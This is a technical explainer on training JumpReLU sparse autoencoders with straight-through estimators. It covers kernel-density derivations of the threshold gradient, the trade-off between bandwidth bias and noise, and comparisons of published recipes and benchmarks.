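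The identity STE can train a network almost as another pseudo-derivative would if the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted. Suppose that two rounding thresholds are at 0 and 1, and that the pseudo-derivative is 0.5 in the lower half of the interval and 1 in the upper half. Under a constant gradient, a weight at 0.5 takes twice as long to reach 0 as to reach 1. With the identity STE, a weight that starts at 0.67 and has two thirds of the learning rate reaches each threshold at the same time as before. The rounded weights in the two networks therefore match, so both networks compute the same gradients. Schoenbauer and colleagues prove that, while the rounded weights match, each step adds an error proportional to the square of the learning rate, provided that the pseudo-derivative is smooth and stays above zero. The Adam optimiser needs no adjustment, because it already rescales each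 weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

One test of this used ResNet50, an image classifier, with 2-bit weights on ImageNet. Under ordinary gradient descent, validation accuracy was 69.8% with the identity STE and 68.8% with a custom pseudo-derivative. Under Adam, it was 70.0% and 69.4%. The two methods agreed on 69% of the final rounded weights under ordinary gradient descent, compared with 76% when the only change was a 1% higher learning rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two methods perform similarly than that their weights follow the same path during training.

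Schoenbauer and colleagues note that their result does not cover thresholds on activations. A stored weight has one value for the whole batch, so a positive pseudo-derivative can rescale its update but can't reverse it. An activation has a different value on every example, so the pseudo-derivative determines how much each example counts. In the three-example backward pass earlier, changing from the identity to the rectangle moved the total gradient from +1.7 to −1.8. Changing the learning rate or starting weight can't, in general, undo that. This is also consistent with the 40-point gap Yin and colleagues found between two pseudo-derivatives in ResNet-20, where they rounded activations.

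For thresholded activations, the width of the surrogate matters mainly relative to the spread of its inputs. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes two ways a fixed width can fail. If the surrogate is much wider than the spread of membrane potentials, neurons far from firing still contribute to the gradient, and if it is much narrower, almost no neurons contribute. Making the width proportional to the threshold doesn't fully solve this, because the surrogate's height can then change too, and small thresholds produce very large gradients.

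An intermediate surrogate width is therefore often best. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) compared three surrogate shapes and found that each gave the fastest and most stable learning at a moderate steepness. Several newer methods adjust the width during training, but *A2SG* (2026) points out that most of them aim for a suitable share of non-zero gradients, which is only an indirect sign that the network is learning well.

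Someone training a deep network can check the width of the surrogate's window by comparing it with the spread of pre-activations in each layer, and repeating the comparison as that spread changes during training. A JumpReLU autoencoder has only one layer of thresholds, so gradient errors don't accumulate across layers, but its results still depend on the window's width.

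## How does kernel density estimation turn the trick into an estimate of a real gradient?

In a deep network, a surrogate gradient may not be the gradient of any loss. But for the thresholds of a JumpReLU autoencoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a straight-through estimator with a suitable window estimates how the expected loss changes with each threshold. It does this through kernel density estimation (KDE), a standard statistical method that estimates how densely data lie around a point from the samples near it. Statisticians have studied KDE's bias and variance for decades, and much of what they know applies here too.

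### The gradient of the expected loss

For an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, the autoencoder's loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ H(zᵢ − θᵢ)

The sum is L0, and λ is the price of each active latent.

Consider one latent with pre-activation z, threshold θ and a decoder direction d of length 1. Let r be the part of x that the rest of the autoencoder leaves unexplained. If the latent is off, the squared error is ‖r‖². If it is on, it adds zd to the reconstruction, and the squared error becomes

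‖r − zd‖² = ‖r‖² − 2z(d·r) + z²

where d·r measures how much of r lies along the latent's direction. The loss therefore consists of a part that doesn't depend on θ, plus

H(z − θ) × [λ + z² − 2z(d·r)]

The bracket is the change in loss from switching the latent on, so switching it off changes the loss by minus the bracket. As in the filter example, the derivative of the expected loss is the boundary term, which here is

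(E[I | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ), with I = 2θ(d·r) − θ²

E[I | z = θ] is the average of I over examples whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the same result from a general theorem about differentiating integrals that contain step functions.

The term I is the increase in squared error when the latent switches off on an example at the threshold, and λ is the decrease in the penalty from having one fewer active latent. If the average I is less than λ, switching the latent off on these examples lowers the average loss, so the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises θ. The density p(θ) determines how many examples a small change in θ affects. Unless no examples lie near the threshold, the derivative is zero only where the average I equals λ, so the density changes how fast θ moves but not where it stops.

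### From the formula to a batch of examples

The formula requires an average over examples with z exactly equal to θ, and a batch will almost never contain one. Engineers who study rare failures have the same problem. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, wanted to know how the probability that a structure fails changes with a design parameter, such as the diameter of a foundation pile. If failure means that a response Y exceeds a level y, the answer is

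p(y) × E[G | Y = y]

where G is the rate at which the response changes with the parameter. This is also a density at a boundary multiplied by an average over cases on that boundary. To estimate it, Au and Cao use samples near the boundary and give the closest ones the most weight.

That weighting is the idea behind KDE. Given N samples, the estimated density at θ is

(1/(Nε)) Σ K((z − θ)/ε)

where the sum runs over the samples, ε is the bandwidth, and the kernel K is a function with an area of 1, usually symmetric. With a rectangular kernel, this is the number of samples in a window of width ε around θ, divided by Nε. To estimate the density multiplied by the average of some quantity, the formula weights each sample by that quantity. For the autoencoder, this gives

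(1/(Nε)) Σ (I − λ) K((z − θ)/ε)

Ordinary back-propagation computes exactly this sum if the programmer chooses the right pseudo-derivatives with respect to θ:

- for the step function in the penalty, −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε);
- for JumpReLU, −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε).

The minus signs appear because raising θ switches latents off. The second expression has an extra factor of θ because the output of JumpReLU jumps by θ at the threshold, whereas the step function jumps by 1. By the chain rule, the JumpReLU expression is multiplied by the slope of the squared error with respect to the latent's output, −2d·(x − x̂), which gives 2θ d·(x − x̂) K/ε. This has the form I × K/ε. The penalty contributes −λK/ε. Training already averages these gradients over the batch, so the estimate needs no separate calculation.

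The estimate converges to the true derivative under the usual conditions for KDE, which Hansen (2009) sets out in *Lecture Notes on Nonparametrics*. The window must shrink as the number of samples grows, but slowly enough that the number of samples inside it still increases.

Some problems don't need a window because the density at the step is already known. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (Lakshtanov, 2026) considers an option that becomes worthless if a share price falls below 80. With the price at 80.1 and less than four days left, ordinary differentiation gave the option's sensitivity to the share price as 0.35, when the true value was about 3.2. The usual remedy in finance replaces the step with a smooth curve of width ε, which introduces a bias of order ε. Lakshtanov's method finds where each simulated path would meet the barrier, computes the payoff on both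 sides, and multiplies the difference by the known density there. This removes the bias, but it works because the simulation draws its random numbers from a normal distribution. We have no such formula for the density of a latent's pre-activations, so it has to be estimated from the batch.

### Why the jump in the reconstruction cancels

The I that back-propagation computes, 2θ d·(x − x̂), differs from the I in the exact formula on every example. Just below the threshold, the latent is off and x − x̂ equals r, so the computed value is 2θ(d·r). Just above the threshold, the latent is on and subtracts about θd from r, so the computed value is about 2θ(d·r) − 2θ². The correct value, 2θ(d·r) − θ², is halfway between them.

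A symmetric kernel gives the two sides equal weight, so the errors cancel as the window shrinks. Ghosh and Huang (1992), in *Optimum Bandwidths and Kernels for Estimating Certain Discontinuous Densities*, describe the general rule that a kernel estimate at a jump converges to a weighted average of the values on the two sides, which is the midpoint if the kernel is symmetric. The midpoint is the right answer here, although it is a defect when estimating a density at the edge of its range. Rajamanoharan and colleagues build the midpoint into their formula by defining H(0) as ½.

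The midpoint is correct only because the loss is quadratic in the latent's output. Averaging the slopes at both ends of a jump is the trapezoid rule, which also makes ReinMax exact for quadratic losses. The cancellation therefore also holds for another penalty that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried, λ(L0/target − 1)², which is quadratic in the number of active latents. Training with this penalty on one layer of Gemma 2 9B produced autoencoders whose L0 was close to the target.

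If the loss is of higher order than squared error, the estimator can be biased even with an infinitely narrow window. Suppose a single latent reconstructs a number x as x when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the loss is the fourth power of the error. Switching the latent off at the threshold θ raises the loss by θ⁴. The slope of the loss has size 4θ³ with the latent off and 0 with it on. The estimator multiplies these slopes by the jump of θ in the reconstruction and averages the results, which gives 2θ⁴, twice the true value. It is worth checking for this bias before relying on the KDE result with a loss other than squared error.

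### One threshold, worked through

The simplest example has a single latent and a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is x when x is above θ and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is λ = 0.04. Examples below θ have a squared error of x², and those above it cost 0.04 each, so the expected loss is

θ³/3 + λ(1 − θ)

Its derivative is θ² − λ, so the best threshold is √0.04 = 0.2. This matches the general formula, since here r = x and the density is 1, so I at the threshold is 2θ² − θ² = θ². For an example at 0.1, turning the latent off adds 0.01 to the squared error, which is less than the 0.04 penalty for keeping it on. At 0.3, turning it off adds 0.09, so keeping it on gives a lower loss.

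With a rectangular kernel of width ε, examples in the upper half of the window have a reconstruction error of zero and contribute only −λ. Those in the lower half contribute 2θx − λ. The average estimate is therefore

(1/ε) × ∫ 2θx dx − λ, with x running from θ − ε/2 to θ

which equals

θ² − εθ/4 − λ

The extra term, −εθ/4, is the bias. It makes the estimate too low, so gradient descent pushes θ too high. On average, training settles where the estimate is zero, at

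θ = ε/8 + √(ε²/64 + λ)

For ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2001. For ε = 0.2, it is 0.227, about 13% too high, and the latent is on for 77% of examples instead of 80%. Because the loss changes slowly near its minimum, this error raises the expected loss only 0.4% above that minimum, so a noticeable threshold error can be very hard to detect from the training loss.

### How the bias depends on the bandwidth

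For a smooth density, the bias of KDE is proportional to the square of the bandwidth. Chen (2025) proves this in *Lecture 6* by expanding the density around the point of interest. If the density slopes upwards, the samples on the right make the estimate too high and those on the left make it too low by the same amount, so the effect of the slope cancels and only the effect of the curvature remains. For a rectangular window of width ε, the bias is approximately ε²p″/24, where p″ is the second derivative of the density.

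This covers the penalty's part of the gradient, which is λ times a density. The reconstruction part differs because its slope changes abruptly at the threshold. In the worked example, the contribution rises with x below θ and is flat above it, so the errors on the two sides don't cancel. Using the midpoint accounts for the jump but leaves a kink. Chen shows that, for a function whose slope is bounded but may change abruptly, the bound on the bias is proportional to the bandwidth instead of its square.

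The same calculation for any smooth density of pre-activations gives a bias of approximately

−(εθ/4) × (p(θ) + θp′(θ))

where p′ is the slope of the density. In the worked example, p = 1 and p′ = 0, so this reduces to −εθ/4. If the density near the threshold falls faster than 1/z, the sign reverses and training settles at a threshold that is too low. The bias may therefore push different latents in different directions.

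How narrow the window needs to be depends on the threshold. In the worked example, the bias is a fraction ε/(4θ) of the reconstruction term, or about 0.1% at θ = 0.2 and ε = 0.001. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and set both ε and the initial thresholds to 0.001. With those values, the fraction would be 25%, so the bias is likely to matter most early in training and for latents whose thresholds stay small.

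Another problem arises when the threshold θ is below ε/2, because the window then extends below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive, and replace negative pre-activations with 0 so that they can't bias the gradient. This doesn't fully work as written in their pseudo-code. Suppose ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.0004. A pre-activation of −0.3 is far outside the window, but the code replaces it with 0, which is inside. Every negative pre-activation then contributes to the gradient for θ. The penalty's part of that gradient pushes θ up, so θ will probably tend not to fall much below ε/2.

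### The price of a narrow window

Shrinking the window reduces the bias but leaves fewer examples in it. The variance of the estimate is approximately proportional to 1/(Nε), so a window ten times narrower needs ten times as many examples to keep the noise the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096 examples. With ε = 0.001 and a density of 1, a batch has about four examples in the window on average, and about 1.7% of batches have none.

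In the worked example at θ = 0.2, the true derivative is zero. Each example just below the threshold contributes about +0.04/ε to the sum, and each one just above contributes −0.04/ε. If a batch happens to have three examples just below and one just above, the estimate is about +0.02, as large as the true derivative at θ = 0.245. The table shows the trade-off at θ = 0.2 for batches of 4,096.

| Bandwidth ε | Examples in the window | Bias | Standard deviation of one batch's estimate | Where θ settles on average |
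|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | −0.00005 | 0.0197 | 0.2001 |
| 0.01 | 41 | −0.0005 | 0.0062 | 0.2013 |
| 0.05 | 205 | −0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.2063 |
| 0.2 | 819 | −0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.2266 |

The noise in one batch is about 400 times the bias at ε = 0.001, while the bias is about nine times the noise at ε = 0.2. For a single batch, the mean squared error is lowest at ε ≈ 0.043, where noise and bias are similar in size.

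That optimum is more than 40 times wider than the bandwidth Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose, ε = 0.001, which they found worked well across models and layers. A narrower bandwidth makes sense because training averages over many batches, which reduces the noise but not the bias. In the worked example, ε = 0.001 would be the best choice for an average over about 78,000 batches. The paper's full training runs used 8 billion tokens, or nearly two million batches. The threshold and the encoder change during training, so the useful averaging period is shorter than the whole run, but still far longer than one batch.

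The researchers gave a similar explanation in replies to readers' questions. They had worried that KDE would fail because each latent is active so rarely, but it worked well. Each step moves the threshold only a little, so the noise averages out over many steps. They also suspected that the penalty matters mainly for latents that fire often, perhaps several times in a batch. Using larger batches with the same total number of tokens didn't help much, and neither did momentum, which averages recent gradients. This suggests that noise wasn't limiting their results.

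O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on medical text with the same bandwidth but batches of only 2,048 tokens. This halves the expected number of examples in the window and raises the standard deviation by about 40%. They also trained on only 49 million tokens, so they had far fewer batches to average over. Their autoencoders still explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose ones. This shows that training can succeed with this much noise, but not that 0.001 was the best bandwidth, because the comparison mainly tests the choice of training text.

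Averaging works less well for rare latents. If the density at a latent's threshold is 0.01 instead of 1, an example falls in its window only about once every 24 batches. The threshold receives no gradient between these examples, and the encoder may have changed by the time the next one arrives.

### Choosing a bandwidth and a kernel

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that automatic methods from the KDE literature might give a more principled way to choose ε. Most of the common rules assume a smooth density, so they would need adjusting. Au and Cao show that when the bias is proportional to εᵏ, the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(2k+1)), where N is the number of samples. That gives N^(−1/5) for a smooth function, but N^(−1/3) for a JumpReLU threshold, where the bias is of order ε. A rule designed for smooth densities would therefore make the window too wide as N grows.

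The exponent also depends on what the estimate is for. In *Mean integrated squared error of kernel estimators*, van Eeden considered the total error over the whole density instead of the error at one point. The best bandwidth then shrinks like N^(−1/5) if the density is smooth, N^(−1/4) if it has kinks and N^(−1/2) if it has jumps. With the wrong exponent, the ratio of the error to that of the best bandwidth grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

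The shape of the kernel matters much less. Hansen compares kernels at their best bandwidths by how many samples each needs for the same accuracy. For a smooth density, the rectangle needs about 7.6% more samples than the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that is theoretically optimal, and the Gaussian needs about 5% more. The gap is somewhat wider for a density with jumps, where van Eeden calculates that the rectangle is 87% as efficient as the best kernel.

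In tests on one layer of Gemma 2 9B with 2 billion training tokens, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the rectangular kernel with triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. They also saw no obvious benefit from higher-order kernels, which take negative values in places to cancel the ε² bias. There is little theoretical reason to expect one, since the usual higher-order kernels reduce the order-ε bias from the kink but don't remove it.

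When readers asked why they had used a rectangular kernel, the researchers said that it was the simplest option and happened to work. They described their use of KDE as a "very high variance regime", in which hardly any activations fall close enough to a threshold to contribute to the estimate, even for the most frequent latents. A slightly better kernel would therefore make little difference. For the same reason, they warned against applying intuitions from more familiar uses of KDE, such as plotting the distribution of a dataset.

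They thought a separate bandwidth for each latent was more promising, because a single value is probably too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but they had no reliable way to adapt it during training. The worked example suggests one difficulty. Keeping the relative bias constant requires a window proportional to θ, while keeping the noise constant requires a wider window when fewer examples fall near the threshold. These requirements conflict for a rare latent with a small threshold.

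## Do the biases show in trained sparse autoencoders?

In the worked example above, a clear threshold error barely changed the expected loss. Errors like this are more likely to show in what a real autoencoder learns, such as how many latents are active and whether they match real features. Published autoencoders do have faults of this kind, but the objective or the architecture could also cause them, so it helps to check whether autoencoders trained without an STE have the same faults.

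### The published recipes on one scale

McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with the same bandwidth (ε = 0.001) and activation scale (mean squared length of 1) as Google DeepMind's 2024 JumpReLU recipe. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same bandwidth for the Qwen3 models, with batches of 20,480 tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a recipe with ε = 2, which is 2,000 times DeepMind's value. The two values are on different scales, because Anthropic scales activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 3,600, about the width of Gemma 2 9B, that length is 60. Dividing 2 by 60 gives a window of 0.033, about 33 times wider than DeepMind's. The next table puts the recipes on the same scale. Its last row is the recipe that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso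 (2026) used on artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*.

| Recipe | Activation length | ε | ε ÷ length | Initial θ ÷ length | Batch size | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4,096 | L0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4,096 | Squared distance from a target L0, plus a frequency penalty |
| Anthropic, n = 3,600 | 60 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 32,768 | tanh of each latent's size |
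| SynthSAEBench | 28 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1,024 | L0, with λ adjusted to reach a target |

The conversion for Anthropic is approximate because its recipe lets the length of each decoder direction vary. A latent's contribution is its output times that length, which starts at about 0.58. Measured by contribution, Anthropic's window is initially about 19 times wider than DeepMind's.

Suppose 100 active latents contribute equally, in perpendicular directions, to an activation of length 1, so each contributes 0.1. DeepMind's window is 1% of that contribution and Anthropic's is a third. If a latent's threshold is 0.05 and the density around it is flat, the bias formula from the worked example gives an error of about 0.5% of the reconstruction term for DeepMind and 17% for Anthropic. But Anthropic's window is 33 times wider and its batch is eight times larger, so about 270 times as many examples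 fall in the window and the noise is about 16 times smaller.

Early in training, Anthropic's window covers practically every example. The encoder weights start very small, so for 131,000 latents and n = 3,600, a latent's pre-activations would initially have a spread of about 0.02 if the activations have no strongly preferred direction. Anthropic also sets each encoder bias so that a latent in an autoencoder of this size initially fires on about 8% of examples, which puts its pre-activations close to the threshold. The thresholds start at about 1.1 (the recipe sets their logarithm to 0.1), so the window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. At this stage, the threshold's gradient is an average over the whole batch rather than an estimate of what happens at the boundary. The window becomes local only as the encoder weights grow.

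The tanh penalty introduces another error, which a narrower window would not remove. Anthropic's penalty for each latent is λ tanh(4a), where a is the latent's output times the length of its decoder direction. This is close to L0 for large a, but it is not quadratic, so averaging the slopes on the two sides of the jump no longer gives the right answer. At a threshold of a = 1, the penalty jumps by 1.0λ, but the averaged slopes give 2.0λ. The error also depends on a detail of the code that most people would consider harmless. If the code takes the absolute value of the output first, as Anthropic's formula does, standard software returns a slope of 0 for an inactive latent, and the estimate is almost 0.

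### The encoder gradient that the 2024 recipe omits

Whether a latent is on depends on the encoder weights w as well as the threshold. The pre-activation is z = w·x + b, so changing w also moves examples across the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues send the pseudo-gradient only to the threshold. In their pseudo-code, the pre-activation receives the ordinary slope of JumpReLU, which is 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off, and they note in a comment that they don't apply the STE there.

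The missing part follows from the formula for θ. Adding a small vector δ to w raises z by δ·x. For an example at the threshold, this has the same effect on whether the latent is on as lowering θ by δ·x. The boundary term for w is therefore

−E[(I − λ)x | z = θ] × p(θ)

where I is again the increase in squared error when the latent switches off. For the bias b, the x disappears and the result is minus the derivative for θ, so it is zero whenever θ is optimal. The term for w need not be. If θ is optimal, the average of I at the threshold equals λ, and what remains is

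−Cov(I, x | z = θ) × p(θ)

The covariance measures how I varies with each coordinate of x among the borderline examples. It is zero only if no coordinate is correlated with how useful the latent would be on those examples. Since w·x is the same for every example at the threshold, the covariance has no component along w. The omitted gradient would therefore at first rotate w without changing its length, which would alter which examples are borderline.

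In a small example of how this can matter, half of the inputs contain a feature, in an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other half don't contain it, but interference from other features makes the encoder read an amount spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Another coordinate, t, is +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it isn't, but the encoder currently doesn't use it. The penalty is λ = 0.04, as before.

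The best threshold for this encoder is 0.4, just above the interference. The latent then misses real amounts between 0.2 and 0.4, which would be worth keeping. If the encoder had a weight of 0.1 on t and a bias lower by 0.1, its readings of real features would stay the same and the interference would drop by 0.2. The threshold could then fall to 0.2, and the expected loss would fall 24%, from 0.0227 to 0.0173.

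Ordinary back-propagation doesn't push the encoder towards this solution, because the interference examples are off and contribute nothing, and the active examples already have no reconstruction error. The boundary term does, because switching on a real example at the threshold lowers the loss by 0.12, while switching on an interference example raises it by 0.20, and t distinguishes the two kinds of example.

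Real training may partly avoid this problem. In DeepMind's recipes, thresholds start very low, so interference initially switches latents on, and the resulting reconstruction error trains the encoder to respond less to that interference. How much the encoder learns this way depends on how quickly the threshold rises above the interference.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues discuss part of the omission. They note that the L0 penalty gives no gradient to parameters other than the threshold, and argue that this isn't necessarily a problem, because the threshold can control sparsity while the other parameters are trained for reconstruction. They compare this to TopK autoencoders, which keep the K largest pre-activations on each input and train everything else for reconstruction alone. But the omitted term also contains I, which is a reconstruction error, so the encoder doesn't receive the full gradient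 of the reconstruction loss either.

Anthropic says that, unlike DeepMind, it lets the gradient flow through the STE to all parameters. However, its published derivative with respect to the pre-activation is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, with no term for the jump. Someone who implemented the published formulas would omit the encoder's boundary term, as DeepMind does. A result from "Anthropic's recipe" may therefore come from either the method in the text or the one in the formulas.

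Including the term would add noise. Each example in the window contributes its whole activation vector, divided by ε, to thousands of encoder weights. With DeepMind's narrow window, a latent might get such a contribution from only a few examples per batch, or from none. This could be a reason to combine the extra gradient with a wider window, as Anthropic does. But neither publication reports an experiment that changes only this term, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively tested its individual choices.

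### Reconstruction against Gated and TopK autoencoders

If the STE did serious damage, JumpReLU autoencoders should reconstruct activations worse than autoencoders trained without it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU autoencoders with two such designs, TopK and Gated autoencoders.

A Gated autoencoder computes two pre-activations per latent. One passes through a step function that decides whether the latent is on, and the other sets its size. With the weight sharing that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, the activation is mathematically the same function as JumpReLU, but it is trained differently. To train the gate, Gated autoencoders replace the step function with a ReLU in two extra loss terms, a second reconstruction error and an L1 penalty proportional to each latent's size. The gate therefore receives exact gradients of a substitute objective.

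Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the autoencoders at three places within each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured quality by putting each reconstruction back into the language model and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated, and as well as or slightly better than TopK.

Since Gated and JumpReLU share an architecture here, the difference between them must come from training. An approximate gradient of the desired loss worked better than an exact gradient of a substitute loss. This doesn't show that the approximation is harmless, because the methods also differ in objective, and L1 harms reconstruction by itself by shrinking the latents it keeps.

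TopK is a better control for threshold errors because it has no learned threshold. The result suggests that, in JumpReLU, the benefit of letting the number of active latents vary between inputs outweighs the harm from any threshold errors. But a comparison with TopK can't show the effect of the missing encoder term. Ordinary back-propagation through a TopK autoencoder also leaves out the effect of changes in which latents are selected, so both designs could have the same defect and score equally well.

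An earlier autoencoder, ProLU, learned its thresholds with a different STE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because previous work had found that it reconstructed activations less faithfully than Gated and TopK autoencoders. ProLU's weaker performance can't be attributed to its estimator without a test that changes only the pseudo-derivative.

Ratings of individual latents also showed no obvious damage. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders without knowing which design each came from, and judged the three designs about equally interpretable. In an automated test, a language model explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and then predicted their activations from the explanations. The differences between designs were small compared with the variation within each. These tests might miss a modest threshold error, because a latent can have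 a clear meaning even if its threshold is slightly too high.

### Latents that are on too often

JumpReLU autoencoders have one visible fault: some of their latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of latents are this active, or about 80 out of 131,000. Gated autoencoders have fewer of them, but when the threshold is lowered to 1% of tokens, they have about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU autoencoders, or more.

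There are two reasons to doubt that the STE causes high-frequency latents, although it could do so by setting their thresholds too low. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found at least as many of these latents in TopK autoencoders, which train no threshold. The estimator is also likely to be most accurate for frequent latents, because more examples tend to fall near their thresholds.

The objective is a more likely cause. An L0 penalty is the same for any active latent, whether its output is large or small. An L1 penalty grows with the output, so it falls most heavily on latents that are often active with large outputs. TopK, like L0, doesn't penalize size. This would explain why JumpReLU and TopK resemble each other here while Gated differs, even though Gated and JumpReLU have the same architecture.

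Gemma Scope 2 provides more direct evidence. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the pseudo-derivative that trains the L0 penalty can also train a penalty on frequency. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on high-frequency latents. With an aggressive version of it, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens in a test on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They kept the same kind of estimator and the same bandwidth, so neither one makes high-frequency latents unavoidable.

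However, a new penalty can hide an estimator's error by offsetting it. It might also worsen reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that removing frequent latents might reduce JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction over Gated autoencoders, if those latents are part of the reason for it. McDougall and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without the penalty that would settle this.

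### When L0 misses its target

If training penalizes the distance from a target L0, thresholds that are wrong on average should make the autoencoder miss the target. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders missed it by a wide margin when random noise was added to the latents before the threshold. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, using the penalty λ(L0/256 − 1)². Most results are averages over 13 runs.

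| Initial noise (standard deviation) | L0 (target 256) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269.5 | 92% |
| 0.082 | 269.0 | 77% |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | 71% |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | 63% |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | 47% |
| 0.607 | 121.7 | 34% |

The 5% overshoot without noise could occur even with an exact gradient. The penalty has zero slope at an L0 of 256, so if one more active latent improves the reconstruction at all, the best L0 is somewhat higher. A larger λ would bring the best L0 closer to the target.

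Baker and Li attribute the results in the two noisiest settings to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than the loss can lower the threshold to compensate. The estimator could be at fault if its gradient is too weak or too noisy. But noise also changes the objective. Every active latent now adds its own noise to the reconstruction, which makes each latent less useful, so the best L0 for the noisy loss may be well below 256. The overshoot at 0.223 is harder to explain this way, although noise can also switch on latents that would otherwise stay off.

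Baker and Li did not vary the bandwidth or search directly for better thresholds at the end of training, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If moving all the thresholds by hand lowered the loss, the cause would be the estimator or the length of training; otherwise, it would be the objective. TopK can't serve as a control because it fixes L0 by design.

Very few people train autoencoders with this much noise, so the more relevant result is that L0 stayed between 268 and 271 without noise and at every noise level up to 0.135. A penalty of this form also gave L0 values close to the target for Gemma 2 9B. The average threshold therefore seems reliable under normal conditions, but individual thresholds can still be wrong, because one latent firing too often can offset another firing too rarely and leave L0 unchanged.

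### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say whether a latent's threshold is in the right place. SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features overlap, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader "parent" feature is present. On average, 34 are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value.

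They matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and computed the latent's F1 score, which is high only if the latent is on for most examples that contain the feature and few that don't. They compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which doesn't use an STE. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can differ between examples. At L0 values of 20 and 25, the two had nearly identical F1 scores and were also close in reconstruction and in how well their decoder directions matched the true features.

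The best F1 of any autoencoder, about 0.88, came from a Matryoshka autoencoder, a version of BatchTopK in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input alone. Logistic regression probes, which are trained on labels for when each feature is present, averaged 0.974. The STE can't explain most of this gap, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders also fall short, and they don't use an STE for a threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the architectures and how they train. All of these autoencoders have fewer latents than there are features, so they can lower squared error by mixing several features in one latent.

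The experiment can detect threshold errors only if they differ between latents, because the software kept adjusting λ during JumpReLU training to hold L0 at its target. If the estimator made every threshold 10% too high, L0 would drop, the software would lower λ, and the thresholds would come back down. Errors that differ between latents are plausible, since the bias depends on each latent's threshold and on the density around it, but the close match with BatchTopK suggests that they weren't large enough to matter much here.

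Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the probes an advantage by trying 499 thresholds for each probe on separate data and keeping the one with the highest F1. They didn't tune the autoencoders' thresholds this way. Part of the gap may come from poorly placed thresholds and the rest from directions that mix features. Tuning each JumpReLU latent's threshold in the same way, with its direction held fixed, would show how much comes from each.

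### Wrong features at the wrong L0

A small threshold error would matter more if the number of active latents (L0) affected which features an autoencoder learns, and *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that it does. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders at different L0 values on artificial data built from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

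This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show why with an example of two features, each either absent or present at size 1. The first is present alone in 40% of examples, both are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.40. Pointing the latent partly towards the second feature reduces the error to about 0.15.

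They also prove a more general result for a simplified TopK autoencoder. Suppose some examples contain features i and j, but only latent i can be active. Tilting latent i towards feature j reduces the error on those examples in proportion to the tilt, and increases the error on all other examples in proportion to the square of the tilt. For a small tilt the reduction is larger, so the correct set of features is not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent will move away from it.

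The proof doesn't use an STE, and the main experiments used BatchTopK, so the objective causes this fault. But the estimator could trigger it in a JumpReLU autoencoder. If a bias makes the thresholds too high, L0 falls, and minimizing the reconstruction loss then starts to mix features. The wrong thresholds would thus lead to wrong directions, and correcting the thresholds after training wouldn't repair the directions.

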